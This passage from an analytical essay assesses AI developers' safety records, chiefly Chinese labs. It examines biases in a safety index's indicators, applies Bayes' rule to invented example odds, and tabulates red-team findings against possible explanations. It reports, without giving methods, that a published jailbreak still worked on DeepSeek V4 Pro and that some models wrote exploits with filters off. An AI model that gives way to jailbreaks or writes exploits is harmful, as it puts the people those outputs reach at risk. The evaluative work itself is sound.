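| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
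| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

The gap nearly disappears for current harms, the area that covers benchmark results and actual incidents. American companies may lose more marks for incidents because they have more users abroad and because journalists and lawyers examine them more closely. But the gap was also small in the 2025 edition, at about 0.26, before the institute added the indicators on incidents and military use.

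The largest gaps are in areas that depend heavily on documents. Several indicators suit Western companies better. One records whether a company reported to the G7's Hiroshima process, and the institute notes that the Chinese companies are not in a G7 country. Another records whether a company signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and two of those assess the company's written policy. A Chinese company might handle employees' warnings well without such a policy, but outsiders could not tell.

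A missing document can also count more than once, which exaggerates how much separate evidence there is. A company with no safety framework scores badly on safety frameworks, and if it signed the Seoul commitments, the institute also records the broken promise under information sharing.

Other indicators help Chinese companies. Chinese law requires them to label AI-generated text and images, so all three get credit for watermarking, while the institute found no text watermarking at Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The institute also lists China's rules on reporting unlawful content under each Chinese company's record on incidents. It says the ratings of Chinese companies largely reflect their regulatory environment rather than independent leadership on safety. Doing what the law requires should count for little as evidence of culture, in America as well as in China, though the reason a company labels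 its output doesn't matter to a buyer.

The institute counts open release both against and in favour of developers. It notes that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no safeguards to stop people from retraining their models, but it credits them under user privacy because customers can run the models on their own machines.

The institute gave the reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation for each area, which should have reduced unfairness. It also warns that its focus on documented practices may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. A low score is therefore better evidence that a company discloses little than that its staff don't care about safety.

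### How far one finding should change a belief

A finding is strong evidence of a poor safety culture only if it would be much less likely at a company with a good one. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds after the finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the company gives safety low priority, divided by its probability if the company takes safety seriously. Suppose a reader begins undecided, with odds of 1 to 1. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

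| Finding | Probability if safety has low priority | Probability if the company takes safety seriously | Likelihood ratio | Belief in low priority rises or falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, hosted by the tester without filters, fail against a jailbreak | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| The developer's own service fails against the same jailbreak | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| A jailbreak published for one model still works on the next | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% |
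| The company delays a valuable release to fix a safety problem | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |

Failure of the self-hosted weights hardly changes the reader's mind, because both kinds of company would often fail that test.

Leaving a known weakness in the next model, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro, is more revealing about a developer's culture. A serious company could still miss the weakness, for instance if the person who read the report had left, but that should happen less often at such a company.

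The numbers depend on the reader's assumptions. Someone who thinks serious companies leave known weaknesses in place 30% of the time, rather than 15%, would use a ratio of 2 and end at 67%. Comparisons with other developers help to estimate that rate. FAR.AI found similar lapses at Google, so a reader who considers Google serious about safety should treat such lapses as fairly common among serious companies and draw a weaker conclusion about DeepSeek.

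The result also depends on the reader's initial estimate. A reader who starts with a 20% chance that a company neglects safety has odds of 1 to 4. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises those to even odds, or 50%, which is still not a firm conclusion.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for every failed test would overstate the evidence. If V4 Pro fails five similar jailbreak tests, the failures probably share a cause, so the last four add little to the first. Five independent findings, each with a ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by 32, but five versions of one finding might only double them. Evidence of different kinds, such as a test result and a broken promise, is closer to independent.

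### Matching the findings to the explanations

The same reasoning applies to the other explanations. The table compares the main findings with the five possible causes of weak safeguards. "Predicted" means we would expect the finding if that cause were the main one, and "contradicted" means we would expect something else. "Neutral" means the finding is about equally likely whether or not that cause is the main one. "Little concern" refers to the company in question, not to Chinese developers as a group, and "regulation" means Chinese regulation.

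A row doesn't help to choose between the explanations if they all predict its finding, however alarming that finding is. The entries are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because some rows rely on overlapping evidence. An explanation that fails as the main cause may still contribute.

| Finding | Little concern | Test conditions | Regulation | Resources | Ideas of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
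| GLM-5.2 answered more biology questions than American models with filters | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted |
| GLM-5.2 had stronger safeguards than DeepSeek V4 in the same tests | Predicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Neutral | Neutral |
| A public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 still worked on V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own API | Predicted | Contradicted | Predicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
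| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was much easier to attack than the ordinary V3.2 | Neutral | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| American models also wrote exploits when testers turned off their filters | Neutral | Predicted | Neutral | Contradicted | Predicted |
| DeepSeek's models filter political content heavily but give way to jailbreaks | Neutral | Neutral | Predicted | Neutral | Predicted |
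| Large, rich Chinese groups published few safety results | Predicted | Neutral | Neutral | Contradicted | Neutral |
| Moonshot removed hacking data after outside criticism, while short of computing power | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| xAI scored about a quarter as much as Anthropic in the index | Predicted | Neutral | Contradicted | Contradicted | Neutral |
| Mistral scored lower than every Chinese company in the index | Predicted | Neutral | Contradicted | Neutral | Predicted |
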